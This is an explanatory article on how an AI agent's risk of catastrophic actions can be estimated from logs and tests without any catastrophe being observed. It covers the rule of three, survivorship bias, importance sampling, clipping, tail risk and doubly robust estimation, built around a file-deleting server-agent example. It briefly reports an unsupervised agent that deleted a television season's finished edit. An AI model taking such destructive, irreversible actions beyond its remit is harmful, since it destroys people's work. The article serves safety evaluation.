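# Learning to avoid catastrophic AI behavior without observing a catastrophe

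## Catastrophes, logs and what a clean record shows

Learning to avoid catastrophic behavior without observing a catastrophe is a problem in machine learning and AI safety. An agent (a program that chooses actions and carries them out) or its overseers must find out that an action is disastrous before anyone takes it. In reinforcement learning, a standard way to train agents, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that led to high rewards. This works when mistakes are tolerable. Evidence about catastrophic actions has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from records of what an earlier system did, judgments about hypothetical cases, milder incidents, or an overseer who knows more than the agent.

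A catastrophe here is an outcome so bad or irreparable that it must not happen even once, whatever its scale. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the word for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors, the crash of a robotic vehicle and risks to whole societies. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a medium-sized case, in which an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season and months of work.

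A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Anyone who has run an agent for a while usually has a log of the situations it met, the actions it took and the outcomes. The policy that produced the log is the logging policy (many papers call it the behavior policy), and the policy that the operator would like to run next is the target policy. Off-policy evaluation uses the logging policy's log to estimate how the target policy would perform. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask how much of the changed agent's risk a company can establish from existing logs when it is about to change a working agent. They begin with logs because the company already has them, while a live trial would expose users to the risk that the company is trying to assess.

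### Why trial and error needs the error

Theorists usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the gap between its performance and that of some good reference policy. The algorithm succeeds if its average regret per step shrinks to zero, however bad its early mistakes were. Plaut and colleagues point out that this standard makes sense only where catastrophe is impossible. Researchers rule out catastrophe by assuming that actions have no permanent effects, that the agent can reverse every effect, or that someone resets the agent after each episode. Without such an assumption, an agent that learns only from its own attempts has no good way to choose, because any action it has not tried could be wonderful or disastrous. The agent also learns little from surviving an action once, because it sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

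An asymptotically optimal agent is one that eventually does as well as anything could from its current position, in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because in some environments the best rewards are available only under rare conditions. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that the agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer reach its own destruction. The proof assumes that no course of action yields near-perfect rewards forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already argued informally that the agent must explore every trap, since a trap might hold treasure. It also notes that once the agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so whatever it does counts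 as optimal under this definition.

The theorem covers agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. It does not apply to an agent that starts with some knowledge or can ask a mentor what to do, because such an agent does not need to try everything.

Depending on the concern, avoiding a catastrophe may require learning which actions are dangerous, how often a given system will take them, or what the system should do when it is unsure. These are separate questions. An operator may be quite certain that deleting the only copy of a file is dangerous but have no idea how often the agent will do it. A precise failure rate will not help the agent decide whether a particular command is dangerous. An agent that stops and asks whenever it is in doubt can be fairly safe without a precise failure rate or a full list of dangerous commands. Logs mainly provide evidence about how often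 the agent takes dangerous actions.

"Without observing" is also ambiguous, because a catastrophe can be unobserved in three ways. It may be missing from one company's log but have happened to others, in which case the company can still read about the television show. It may never have happened anywhere but be easy to describe, in which case a judge can label the described episode as catastrophic without anyone living through it. Or nobody may have thought of it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses this third case. Developers can fix or plan for the failures they know about, such as an agent deleting an important database, but they must also decide when to stop looking for failures they have not encountered.

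### A server agent and its log

Suppose an agent frees disk space on a company's servers. It can *archive*, *overwrite* or *purge* each old file. The company has a log of 10,000 decisions, and no file in the log was harmed.

| Action | Times in the log | True chance of destroying the only copy | Probability under the logging policy | Probability under the target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| archive | 9,800 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
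| overwrite | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| purge | 0 | unknown | 0 | 0 |

The company cannot see the column of true chances. An overwrite destroys a file only when that file was the sole copy, which is rare, and 200 overwrites would cause 0.2 losses on average. The chance of no loss is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so the clean log is to be expected.

The company now wants to switch to the target policy, which overwrites half the time because that frees space faster. Its true risk is 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 per decision, which is 25 times the logging policy's risk of 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002. Over the next 10,000 decisions, the chance of permanently destroying at least one file would be 18% under the logging policy and above 99% under the target policy.

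Purging might be harmless, or it might destroy the file every time, and the log would be the same either way. Zhao and colleagues point out more generally that models which produce the same logs can make different predictions about the changed system.

### The rule of three

Statisticians have a standard way to read a record with no bad events in it. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe on each decision, and suppose that p stays the same and that the decisions are independent. Then the chance of n clean decisions in a row is (1 − p)^n. Now find the value of p at which so long a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

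(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which says that when n trials produce no events, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk is about 3/n. If the risk were any higher, n trials would produce no events less than 5% of the time.

Medicine has long used the rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, and suggested using it for n above 30. People who test AI agents now use it too. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses it to decide how many runs its experiments need. Showing that an agent does damage in under 1% of runs takes a few hundred runs without damage.

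For the server log, n is 10,000 and the bound is 0.0003. The bound holds for the logging policy, whose true risk is 0.00002, but not for the target policy, whose true risk is 0.0005. A manager who took the clean log as proof that "the agent" is safe under either policy would therefore approve a policy whose risk is above the supposed upper limit. The mistake comes from applying the bound to a different mixture of actions from the one tested, not from bad luck or the 5% allowance for flukes. Of the 10,000 trials, 9,800 carry no information about overwriting.

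Only the 200 overwrites are evidence about the risk of overwriting. Taken alone, they give an upper bound of 3/200 = 0.015 per overwrite. For a policy that overwrites half the time and otherwise archives harmlessly, the bound is 0.0075 per decision. This per-decision bound is valid, but it is 15 times the true risk and 25 times the figure that the whole log seemed to give.

The rule also can't show which action is dangerous. Applied to each action separately, it gives overwriting a bound 49 times as high as archiving because the log holds 49 times as many archive decisions. The ratio would be the same if overwriting were perfectly safe. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule to compare interventions for similar reasons, and adds that combining several such bounds compounds its pessimism.

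The phrase "n trials" also implies that n was fixed beforehand, but developers tend to test, look at the results, repair something and test again until they are satisfied. Li and colleagues designed their method for this way of testing. They treat it as a version of an old problem in ecology, which is to estimate how likely the next animal sighted is to belong to a species not yet seen. Their upper bound on the chance that the next run contains a new kind of failure holds at every moment simultaneously, so a developer can check it as often as desired and stop when it is low enough. The bound limits how frequent the unseen failures are but does not measure how bad they are. A developer who counts only catastrophes as failures, and has seen none, must still estimate a small probability from runs that contain no failures.

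### Logs that a catastrophe would have ended

Suppose a thousand companies each run the target policy for 2,000 decisions, and any company that loses a file switches the agent off and discards its log. About 368 companies lose no files. Their logs hold 736,000 decisions and no catastrophes, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.000004 on the risk per decision, about 120 times lower than the true risk.

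The arithmetic is correct, but if a catastrophe removes a log from the sample, every remaining log is clean whatever the risk, so a clean log is no evidence about the risk. Counting the companies that started solves this problem. Someone who knows that 1,000 started and 632 dropped out, and roughly when, can easily estimate the true rate. An operator who decided beforehand to follow one particular agent, whatever happened to it, can also use the rule of three, because that agent could have failed and its clean record is therefore evidence about the risk.

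Plaut and colleagues define the payoff of each step as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened before. The product of these chances is the chance of getting through the whole period without a catastrophe. This definition is convenient because steps after a catastrophe no longer matter. In data, the same condition means that everything recorded at step 5,000 comes from agents that survived the first 4,999. The problem is worst when a catastrophe would also have removed the observer, because nobody would then be left to count how many agents started.

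### Why testing alone cannot reach very low rates

The company could ignore the old log and test the target policy directly. Testing on live servers would lose about one file every 2,000 decisions, but losses on a copy of the servers do no harm. A few thousand simulated decisions would very probably expose a risk as large as 0.0005, so testing is the right approach for risks of that size.

This stops being true as the tolerable risk shrinks, and a standard of "not even once" makes it very small. Suppose the agent will make N decisions over its deployment and the company accepts a total chance δ of a catastrophe. Each decision may then carry a risk of at most about δ/N, and by the rule of three the company needs n = 3N/δ clean trials to show that the risk is that low. If δ is 1%, the test must run 300 times as long as the deployment.

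Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a common requirement for flight software, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testing one unit would take 10 billion hours on average, or 1.14 million years, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years. (A clean test at 95% confidence takes three times as long, since the first failure arrives after 1/p missions on average, where p is the failure probability per mission, and the rule of three requires 3/p missions without a failure.) The requirement is not excessive, since even a rate of one failure in a billion hours leaves a chance of about one in ten that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will suffer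 such a failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

Repairing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward does not remove the need for very long testing, because the faults that remain are the ones that almost never cause failures. Butler and Finelli tried this approach on experimental data. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

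Running tests faster than inputs arrive in real use helps a little. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing could show that a system meets the one-in-a-billion standard if it receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. Some agents that make few important decisions may be more like that system than like an autopilot. In their retrospective, *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They wrote that the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that judges its results can be trusted. They also objected to being credited with a fixed numerical limit. They held that how much one can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence one wants, but that some requirements are well beyond reach before a system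 has been in use.

A clean test of an AI agent can leave a lot undecided even when the count is right. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluations that break a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent at each one several times. If the agent fails all ten tries at each of four milestones, we can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts in deployment, provided every failure sends it back to the beginning. If it keeps the milestones it has already passed, the same guarantee covers only 10 attempts. Both figures depend on the paper's "transport assumption", which the test does not check, that the agent does no better from any state it reaches in deployment than it did from the prepared states in the test.

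### What a prior adds

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor bring in other knowledge through a prior, a distribution of belief over possible failure rates, which the assessor then updates on the data to get a posterior. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show that, for an assessor who starts with almost no opinion, a system that has run for t0 hours without failure has a t0/(t0 + t) chance of lasting another t hours. The odds are therefore even that it will last as long again. Ten thousand clean decisions by the server agent would then support even odds that the next ten thousand under the same policy will also be clean.

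A stronger prior gives a stronger conclusion, and Littlewood and Strigini show that most of the confidence can come from the prior rather than the test. In one of their worked cases, an assessor watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must have put the chance at 45.8% before the test began, so the test added only about four percentage points.

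*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses a medical example to show how much the prior matters when nothing has gone wrong. Doctors have given a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on scans, to 167 patients, and none has had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. Priors that statisticians call "noninformative" give bounds from 1.8% down to nearly zero. With the same data, a prior centered on the old agent's known risk of 0.15% gives a bound of 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound.

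Winkler and colleagues conclude that one should state candidly what one knows and not aim for caution. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) argues for caution, because with few or no failures, conclusions depend so heavily on the prior that an unjustified one is dangerous. In its method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the partial beliefs that he or she can defend, and then uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

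For catastrophes, erring on the side of caution seems to me to avoid the problem that Winkler and colleagues describe, at least where the number is used directly in deciding whether to deploy.

A risk estimate that is too high can then only delay a launch. But in their own cautionary case, exaggerating one risk hid another. A newborn was the first to test positive in a screening program after some 13,000 correct negatives. A cautiously high estimate of the test's false-positive rate put the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8%, while their considered prior gave 5.3%. Similarly, when a company compares two policies, overestimating the old one's risk can make the new one look better than it is.

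Neither approach helps the server company if it centers its prior on the wrong risk. Centering the prior on the old product's risk was reasonable for the contrast agent, but for the target policy it would mean starting from about 0.00002, and the true risk is 25 times that. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent methods that use evidence from before a change to assess the system after it, some of which assume that the change was an improvement. Here the change increased the risk, and no number of clean decisions could have revealed that. The company does know how the two policies differ, because it can get the old policy's rate of overwriting files from the log and the new policy's rate from its rule.

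## Importance sampling from another policy's log

Because the company knows both policies, it can use importance sampling to estimate the target policy's risk from the log. This method weights each logged decision by the probability that the target policy would make it, divided by the probability that the logging policy would. The importance weight is 0.50/0.02, or 25, for each overwrite and 0.50/0.98, or about 0.51, for each archive decision.

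### Why the weighted average is right on average

Write μ(a|s) for the probability that the logging policy takes action a in situation s, and π(a|s) for the same probability under the target policy. Let d(s) be the share of decisions that arise in situation s, and r(s,a) the chance that action a causes a catastrophe there. The target policy's risk per decision, summed over all situations and actions, is

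Σ d(s) × π(a|s) × r(s,a)

Multiplying and dividing by μ(a|s) leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ d(s) × μ(a|s) × [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)] × r(s,a)

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w. The second sum is an average over what the logging policy does, and the log is a sample of exactly that. So if c is 1 for a logged decision that ended in catastrophe and 0 for any other, the company can estimate the target policy's risk as

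(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / n

The expected value of each term is the target policy's risk, so the expected value of their average is too, which makes the average an unbiased estimator. It requires no theory of why files get destroyed, but the log must record every action, its probability and its outcome, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out. The estimator fails if the target policy takes actions that the logging policy never took.

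### Sequences of decisions

Most agents make many decisions in a row, and an early one can change what happens later. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the policy's probability of each action and the environment's probability of each next situation. Both policies face the same environment, so dividing the sequence's probability under the target policy by its probability under the logging policy cancels the environment's probabilities and leaves the product of the ratios π/μ for each step. The plain estimator multiplies the total loss of each logged sequence by this product and averages over sequences.

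The per-decision version multiplies a loss at step t only by the ratios up to step t, because later actions cannot affect an earlier loss. Suppose the agent handles files in batches of three, and in one batch it destroys the first file by overwriting it, archives the second and overwrites the third. The plain weight on the loss of the first file is 25 × 0.51 × 25, or about 319, while the per-decision weight is 25. The estimator stays unbiased and usually varies less from log to log. It offers no improvement when the catastrophe comes at the last step, because the two weights are then equal.

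The self-normalized version divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. A batch of three overwrites has a weight of 25³ = 15,625, so if one such batch in a log of 10,000 destroyed a file, the plain estimate of the risk per batch would be at least 1.56, which is impossible for a probability. A self-normalized estimate cannot exceed the largest loss in the log. It is slightly biased, but the bias vanishes as the log grows. In *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) combine the two forms to keep this limit and some of the plain estimator's simplicity. They report better results than with either form alone, especially when the analyst has the logging probabilities wrong.

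The marginal version drops the product. It weights each step by how often the target policy reaches the current situation at that step, relative to the logging policy, times the ratio for the current action. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) introduced this idea for very long sequences. According to the review by Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, the squared error of the product-based estimators can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, while that of the marginal estimator grows roughly with the cube of the length. The marginal version assumes that the recorded situation contains everything relevant about the past. The analyst must also estimate how often each policy reaches each situation, and nobody has observed this for the target policy.

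### Effective sample size

Heavy weights mean that a few decisions dominate the estimate. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information as the weighted log:

effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same and 1 when only one case has a nonzero weight. The server log has 9,800 weights of 0.51 and 200 weights of 25, which add up to 10,000. Their squares add up to about 127,551, so the effective sample size is 10,000² / 127,551, or 784.

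The weights multiply over a sequence of decisions, so the effective sample size falls quickly as the sequence gets longer. The average squared weight is 12.8 for one server decision and 12.8^H for a batch of H files. Because the weights average 1, the true effective sample size of 10,000 batches is 10,000 / 12.8^H, which is 61 for batches of two files, about 5 for batches of three, and less than 1 for batches of four.

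Policies that differ only slightly have the same problem over longer sequences. If the target policy overwrote 3% of files where the logging policy overwrote 2%, the average squared weight would be only 1.005 per decision, but 10,000 sequences of a thousand decisions each would have an effective sample size of only about 62. Language models produce long sequences because they choose their output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) notes that modest differences at each token can accumulate into extremely uneven weights. *TeamTR* (2026) measured the effect in a team of three language-model agents solving mathematics problems. When old runs were reused, the effective sample size was 42% of the batch after one agent was updated and 18% after two were updated. Effective sample sizes can be far smaller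 with hospital data. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports 94 out of 44,894 patients, and *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports 1.9 out of 500.

The measure can also miss the problem it is meant to detect, because the largest weights belong to sequences that the logging policy hardly ever produces. In about 73% of logs of 10,000 four-file batches, no batch contains more than two overwrites. Applying the formula to the weights in such a log gives about 76, although the true figure is below 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the same problem in a small test environment where the variance of the weights can be calculated exactly. The variance was 2.8 for sequences of 4 steps, 256 for 16 steps and 5.8 billion for 64 steps. When the survey estimated the variance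 from 100,000 simulated sequences, the estimate for 64 steps was lower than the one for 32, although the true variance increases with length.

### An estimate of zero, plus or minus zero

For single decisions, though, 784 is the correct figure, and it looks adequate. It is 7.8% of the log, a little under the 10% that *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* cites as a common minimum. The company could use this log to get a decent estimate of how much disk space the target policy would free.

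Importance sampling gives a very bad estimate of the catastrophe's probability. The log should contain 0.2 destroyed files on average, and each adds 25/10,000 = 0.0025 to the estimate, which is five times the true risk of 0.0005.

| Destroyed files in the log | Chance of such a log | Estimated risk | Estimated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.0050 | 0.0035 |
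| 3 or more | 0.1% | 0.0075 or more | 0.0043 or more |

The estimator is unbiased, since its average over all possible logs is exactly 0.0005. But the estimate from any single log is far off. Four times out of five the company gets zero, and otherwise it gets at least five times the true value.

The last column is worse, because it is supposed to warn the company about the first problem. Analysts estimate the standard error from the spread of the terms wc, and in a log without a catastrophe every term is zero, so they report a risk of 0 with a standard error of 0. The real standard error is 0.0011, more than twice the real risk. Researchers who simulate rare events know about this problem. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) compares its method's variance with that of ordinary simulation, and leaves out every run in which ordinary simulation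 found no event, because the zero variance in those runs is meaningless. *Safe Start* (2026) counts an estimate as good only if it lies within a set fraction of the true probability, which rules out any estimate of zero.

The effective sample size does not reveal the problem because it is calculated only from the weights, which depend on the actions and not on their outcomes. It would be 784 whether overwriting was harmless or destroyed every file. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) points out that the original definition, a ratio of two variances, depends on the quantity being estimated, so the same weighted sample can be suitable for one quantity and very poor for another. For the destruction of files, this ratio makes the server log equivalent to 400 decisions under the target policy, in which one would expect 0.2 catastrophes.

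Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, report a similar mismatch from an experiment. They estimated how often a small language model turns a children's story toxic, which for one prompt was about once in 80,000 stories. A baseline that allocated its 14,336 samples at random returned zero in 91% of runs, and it also had the highest effective sample size of all the methods compared. (The paper describes this measure as counting only samples that contain the event, which is hard to square with so many zeros.)

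### The data that would help

How many decisions would the company have to log before the estimate became reliable? Suppose the logging policy causes catastrophes at a rate of q per decision, and every catastrophe has the same weight w. The target policy's risk is then wq. The terms wc have a variance of about w²q, so the standard error of their average is w × √(q/n). Dividing the error by the risk gives

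relative error ≈ w√(q/n) / (wq) = 1/√(nq)

The weight cancels, and nq is the expected number of catastrophes in the log. For the server log, the relative error is 1/√0.2, or 224%. The error is larger if the catastrophes have different weights.

Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 logged catastrophes. The logging policy would take five million decisions to produce that many, and the target policy would take 200,000. Either way, the company loses 100 files. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) similarly calculates that a robot that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 runs needs 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures. A robot can fail that many times in a simulator, but if an outcome must not happen even once, no acceptable log can contain enough examples of it.

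Yin and colleagues split the estimator's squared error into a part that comes from the randomness of outcomes and a part that comes from which situations and actions the log contains. In the server log, 99.9% of the error comes from the randomness of outcomes. The company has enough overwrites to know how often the agent overwrites, but whether any of them destroyed a sole copy depends on chance.

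### Clipping the weights

The standard remedy for extreme weights is to cap them. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes this as common practice in training language models and notes that it adds bias. With a cap of 10, a server log with one destroyed file gives an estimate of 0.001 instead of 0.0025. The average over all logs falls to 0.0002, which is 40% of the true risk. When the estimator adds up harms, capping can only lower the estimate, so the bias understates the risk.

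The usual justification for clipping also fails here. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) sets the cap by minimizing an estimate of the mean squared error, which is sensible when the goal is a high average reward. For the server's catastrophe risk, the cap that minimizes the true mean squared error is about 4.2, and it gives an average estimate of one-sixth of the true risk. An estimator that always returned zero would have less than half the typical error of the unclipped estimator (0.0005 against 0.0011). Mean squared error is therefore a poor guide for rare catastrophes, because underestimating their risk can reduce it. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how many orders of magnitude an estimate is from the truth, which makes the error of a zero estimate infinite.

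The company also cannot easily bound the bias that clipping introduces. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that this bias is at most the variance of the weights divided by one less than the cap. For the server log with a cap of 10, the bound is 11.8/9, or about 1.3, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping makes no difference in the 82% of logs without a catastrophe, because importance sampling can reweight only failures that someone has sampled, as *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes.

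### Confidence bounds

A cautious company would ask for an upper limit on the risk rather than a best guess. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, runs from 0 to 0 when the log is clean. Better bounds do exist. The target policy's risk is an average of wc under the logging policy, so it cannot be larger than the largest weight times the logging policy's own risk. The rule of three limits the logging policy's risk to 3/n, and the target policy's risk is therefore at most

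25 × 3/10,000 = 0.0075

The 200 overwrites alone already gave this bound, and a harmless action would still get the same one. The bound also loosens quickly as sequences get longer. For 10,000 clean batches of two files, the upper limit on the risk per batch is 625 × 0.0003, or about 19%, and for batches of three it exceeds 100%.

More refined bounds also use the observed spread of the terms. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives one for the failure probability of a control system, which tightens as the empirical variance falls. The paper attributes lower variance to sampling that concentrates on the failures. However, the variance also falls to zero when sampling misses every failure, and then only the term for the largest weight keeps the bound above zero.

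Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, show that the squared error of the marginal estimator is at most one divided by the effective sample size. For the server log, the typical error is then at most 1/√784, or 0.036. That would be fine for estimating an agent's success rate, but it is about 70 times the risk being estimated here. They conclude that the auditor should run a limited number of new trials in cases that are common under the target policy but rare in the log, which here means more overwrites.

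### Estimating the tail instead of the mean

The mean may be the wrong target, since an average can hide a small chance of disaster. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) proposed estimating the whole distribution of losses under the target policy. For each possible loss t, the analyst adds up the weights of the logged decisions whose loss was at most t, and divides by n. The analyst can then compute any measure of risk from the resulting curve, and one error bound for the curve covers a large class of them.

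One popular measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 0.1%. If a destroyed file counts as a loss of 1 and the target policy destroys a file in 0.05% of decisions, half of its worst 0.1% are catastrophes and the true CVaR is 0.5. A log with no catastrophes gives a CVaR estimate of 0. With one catastrophe in the log, the estimated catastrophe rate is 0.25%, which more than fills the worst 0.1%, so the CVaR estimate is 1. The estimate is always 0 or 1, and it averages 0.18 rather than the true 0.5. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) makes the general point that an unbiased estimate of the distribution can still produce a biased estimate of the risk.

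Estimating risk further into the tail also leaves less data to use. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates that a CVaR estimate effectively uses only the tail's share of the sample, so an estimate for the worst 0.1% of 10,000 decisions uses only ten of them. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) finds that an error bound for learning from preferences contains a factor that grows with the inverse square of the tail's share, so a tail one-tenth as large needs a hundred times the data for the same guarantee.

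Wan, Li and Wu (2026) prove in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* that, as the log grows, the error in learning a policy shrinks as fast under CVaR and many other risk measures as it does when maximizing the average. The error can still be much larger under CVaR, because the bound includes a constant that depends on the risk measure. For CVaR with losses between 0 and 1, this constant is one divided by the tail's share, or 1,000 for the worst 0.1%. It multiplies an error that is already large. For a policy that always overwrites, the sharper of their two bounds for a single policy allows the estimated distribution to be off by 0.53 at 95% confidence, when the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.001.

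Their learning method behaves sensibly when no decision in the log caused any loss. It picks the policy with the best guaranteed performance, which is the estimate minus a penalty for uncertainty. In such a log all policies have the same estimate, so the penalty favors the one that the log covers best. For the server company, that policy is to always archive. This is a good choice, but the method would make the same choice if overwriting were safe, so it gives the company a cautious default without any information about the danger.

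Extreme value theory can estimate losses larger than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, losses above a high threshold follow a known family of curves, so an analyst can fit the curve to moderately large losses and extend it to larger ones. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) used this to train policies in simulations, including one of hedging financial options, and outperformed methods that used only the observed losses. A follow-up, *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), tested a hedging policy on 3,000 extreme market scenarios and found that modeling the tail in training cut the largest error from 114 to 84. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies a related method to scores that measure how close a model came to failure on each task, and trains the model so that its results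 on a few tasks accurately forecast its worst result on many.

This is the only reply to the zero-estimate problem that can produce a positive estimate without a catastrophe in the data. It works if losses vary in severity and the severe ones continue the pattern of the moderate ones, which is plausible for hedging errors. In the server log, every loss is 0 and a file either had another copy or did not, so there are no moderate losses to fit a curve to.

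## Doubly robust estimation

Importance sampling uses only the outcomes that the log contains. Another approach is to fit an outcome model, which predicts the chance of a catastrophe for each situation and action, and then average its predictions over the actions that the target policy would take. Statisticians call this the direct method. If r̂(s,a) is the model's prediction, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|sᵢ) × r̂(sᵢ,a)

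where i runs over the n logged decisions and a over the possible actions.

The direct method uses no importance weights, so its estimates vary little from log to log, but they can be biased. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that analysts usually fit the model without regard to the target policy, so it may be accurate for actions that the policy rarely takes and poor for those it takes often. Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the size of the bias is generally hard to work out from the data.

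### Correcting the model with weighted errors

A doubly robust estimator starts from the direct estimate and adds a correction. For each logged decision, the analyst takes the residual, which is the actual outcome minus the predicted one, and multiplies it by the importance weight:

(1/n) × Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|sᵢ) × r̂(sᵢ,a) + wᵢ × (cᵢ − r̂(sᵢ,aᵢ)) ]

If the model predicts too little harm, the residuals are positive on average and the correction raises the estimate. According to *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007), survey statisticians proposed estimators of this form in the 1970s, and James Robins and others developed a more general version in the 1990s. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) applied the technique to logged decisions.

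Doubly robust estimation works well for common outcomes. Suppose the server company wants to estimate how much disk space the target policy would free. Overwriting a file frees 10 GB and archiving it frees 2 GB, so the right answer is 6 GB per decision. If the log contains 214 overwrites instead of 200, importance sampling gives 6.35 GB. A model that wrongly puts overwriting at 8 GB gives a direct estimate of 5 GB. The doubly robust estimate, from the same log and model, is 6.07 GB.

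Dudík and colleagues found the same pattern on nine public classification datasets, where they hid all but one outcome per case and then estimated a classifier's error rate. The direct method had a large bias, while importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator had none. The doubly robust estimates were closer to the true error rate than those from importance sampling.

### Why one correct ingredient is enough

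In a given situation, an action has true risk r, and the model predicts r + Δ. The logging policy takes the action with probability μ, but the analyst believes the probability is μ̂ and so uses the weight π/μ̂.

The direct part of the estimate contributes π(r + Δ). The action appears in the log with probability μ, and its residual averages r − (r + Δ) = −Δ, so the correction contributes μ × (π/μ̂) × (−Δ). Adding the two gives

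πr + π × (1 − μ/μ̂) × Δ

The correct value is πr, and the rest is bias. The bias is zero if either the outcome model is right (Δ = 0) or the logging probability is right (μ̂ = μ). The same holds after summing over all actions and situations.

When both are wrong, the bias is the product of the two errors. Suppose the company's model puts the risk of overwriting at 0.0015 instead of 0.001, and the company believes the old policy overwrote 2.5% of files instead of 2%. The direct estimate is then 50% too high and the importance-sampling estimate is 20% too low on average, but the doubly robust estimate is only 10% too high.

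The proof assumes that the model was fitted without using the log. Jiang and Li therefore advise fitting the model on separate data, or splitting the log and using one part to fit the model and the other to compute the correction.

A product of two errors is small only if neither error is very large, and the magnitude of the factor (1 − μ/μ̂) grows without bound as μ̂ approaches zero. If the company believed the old policy overwrote 0.5% of files, the factor would be −3. The corrected estimate would then be three times as far from the truth as the model's estimate alone, in the opposite direction.

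### When both ingredients are slightly wrong

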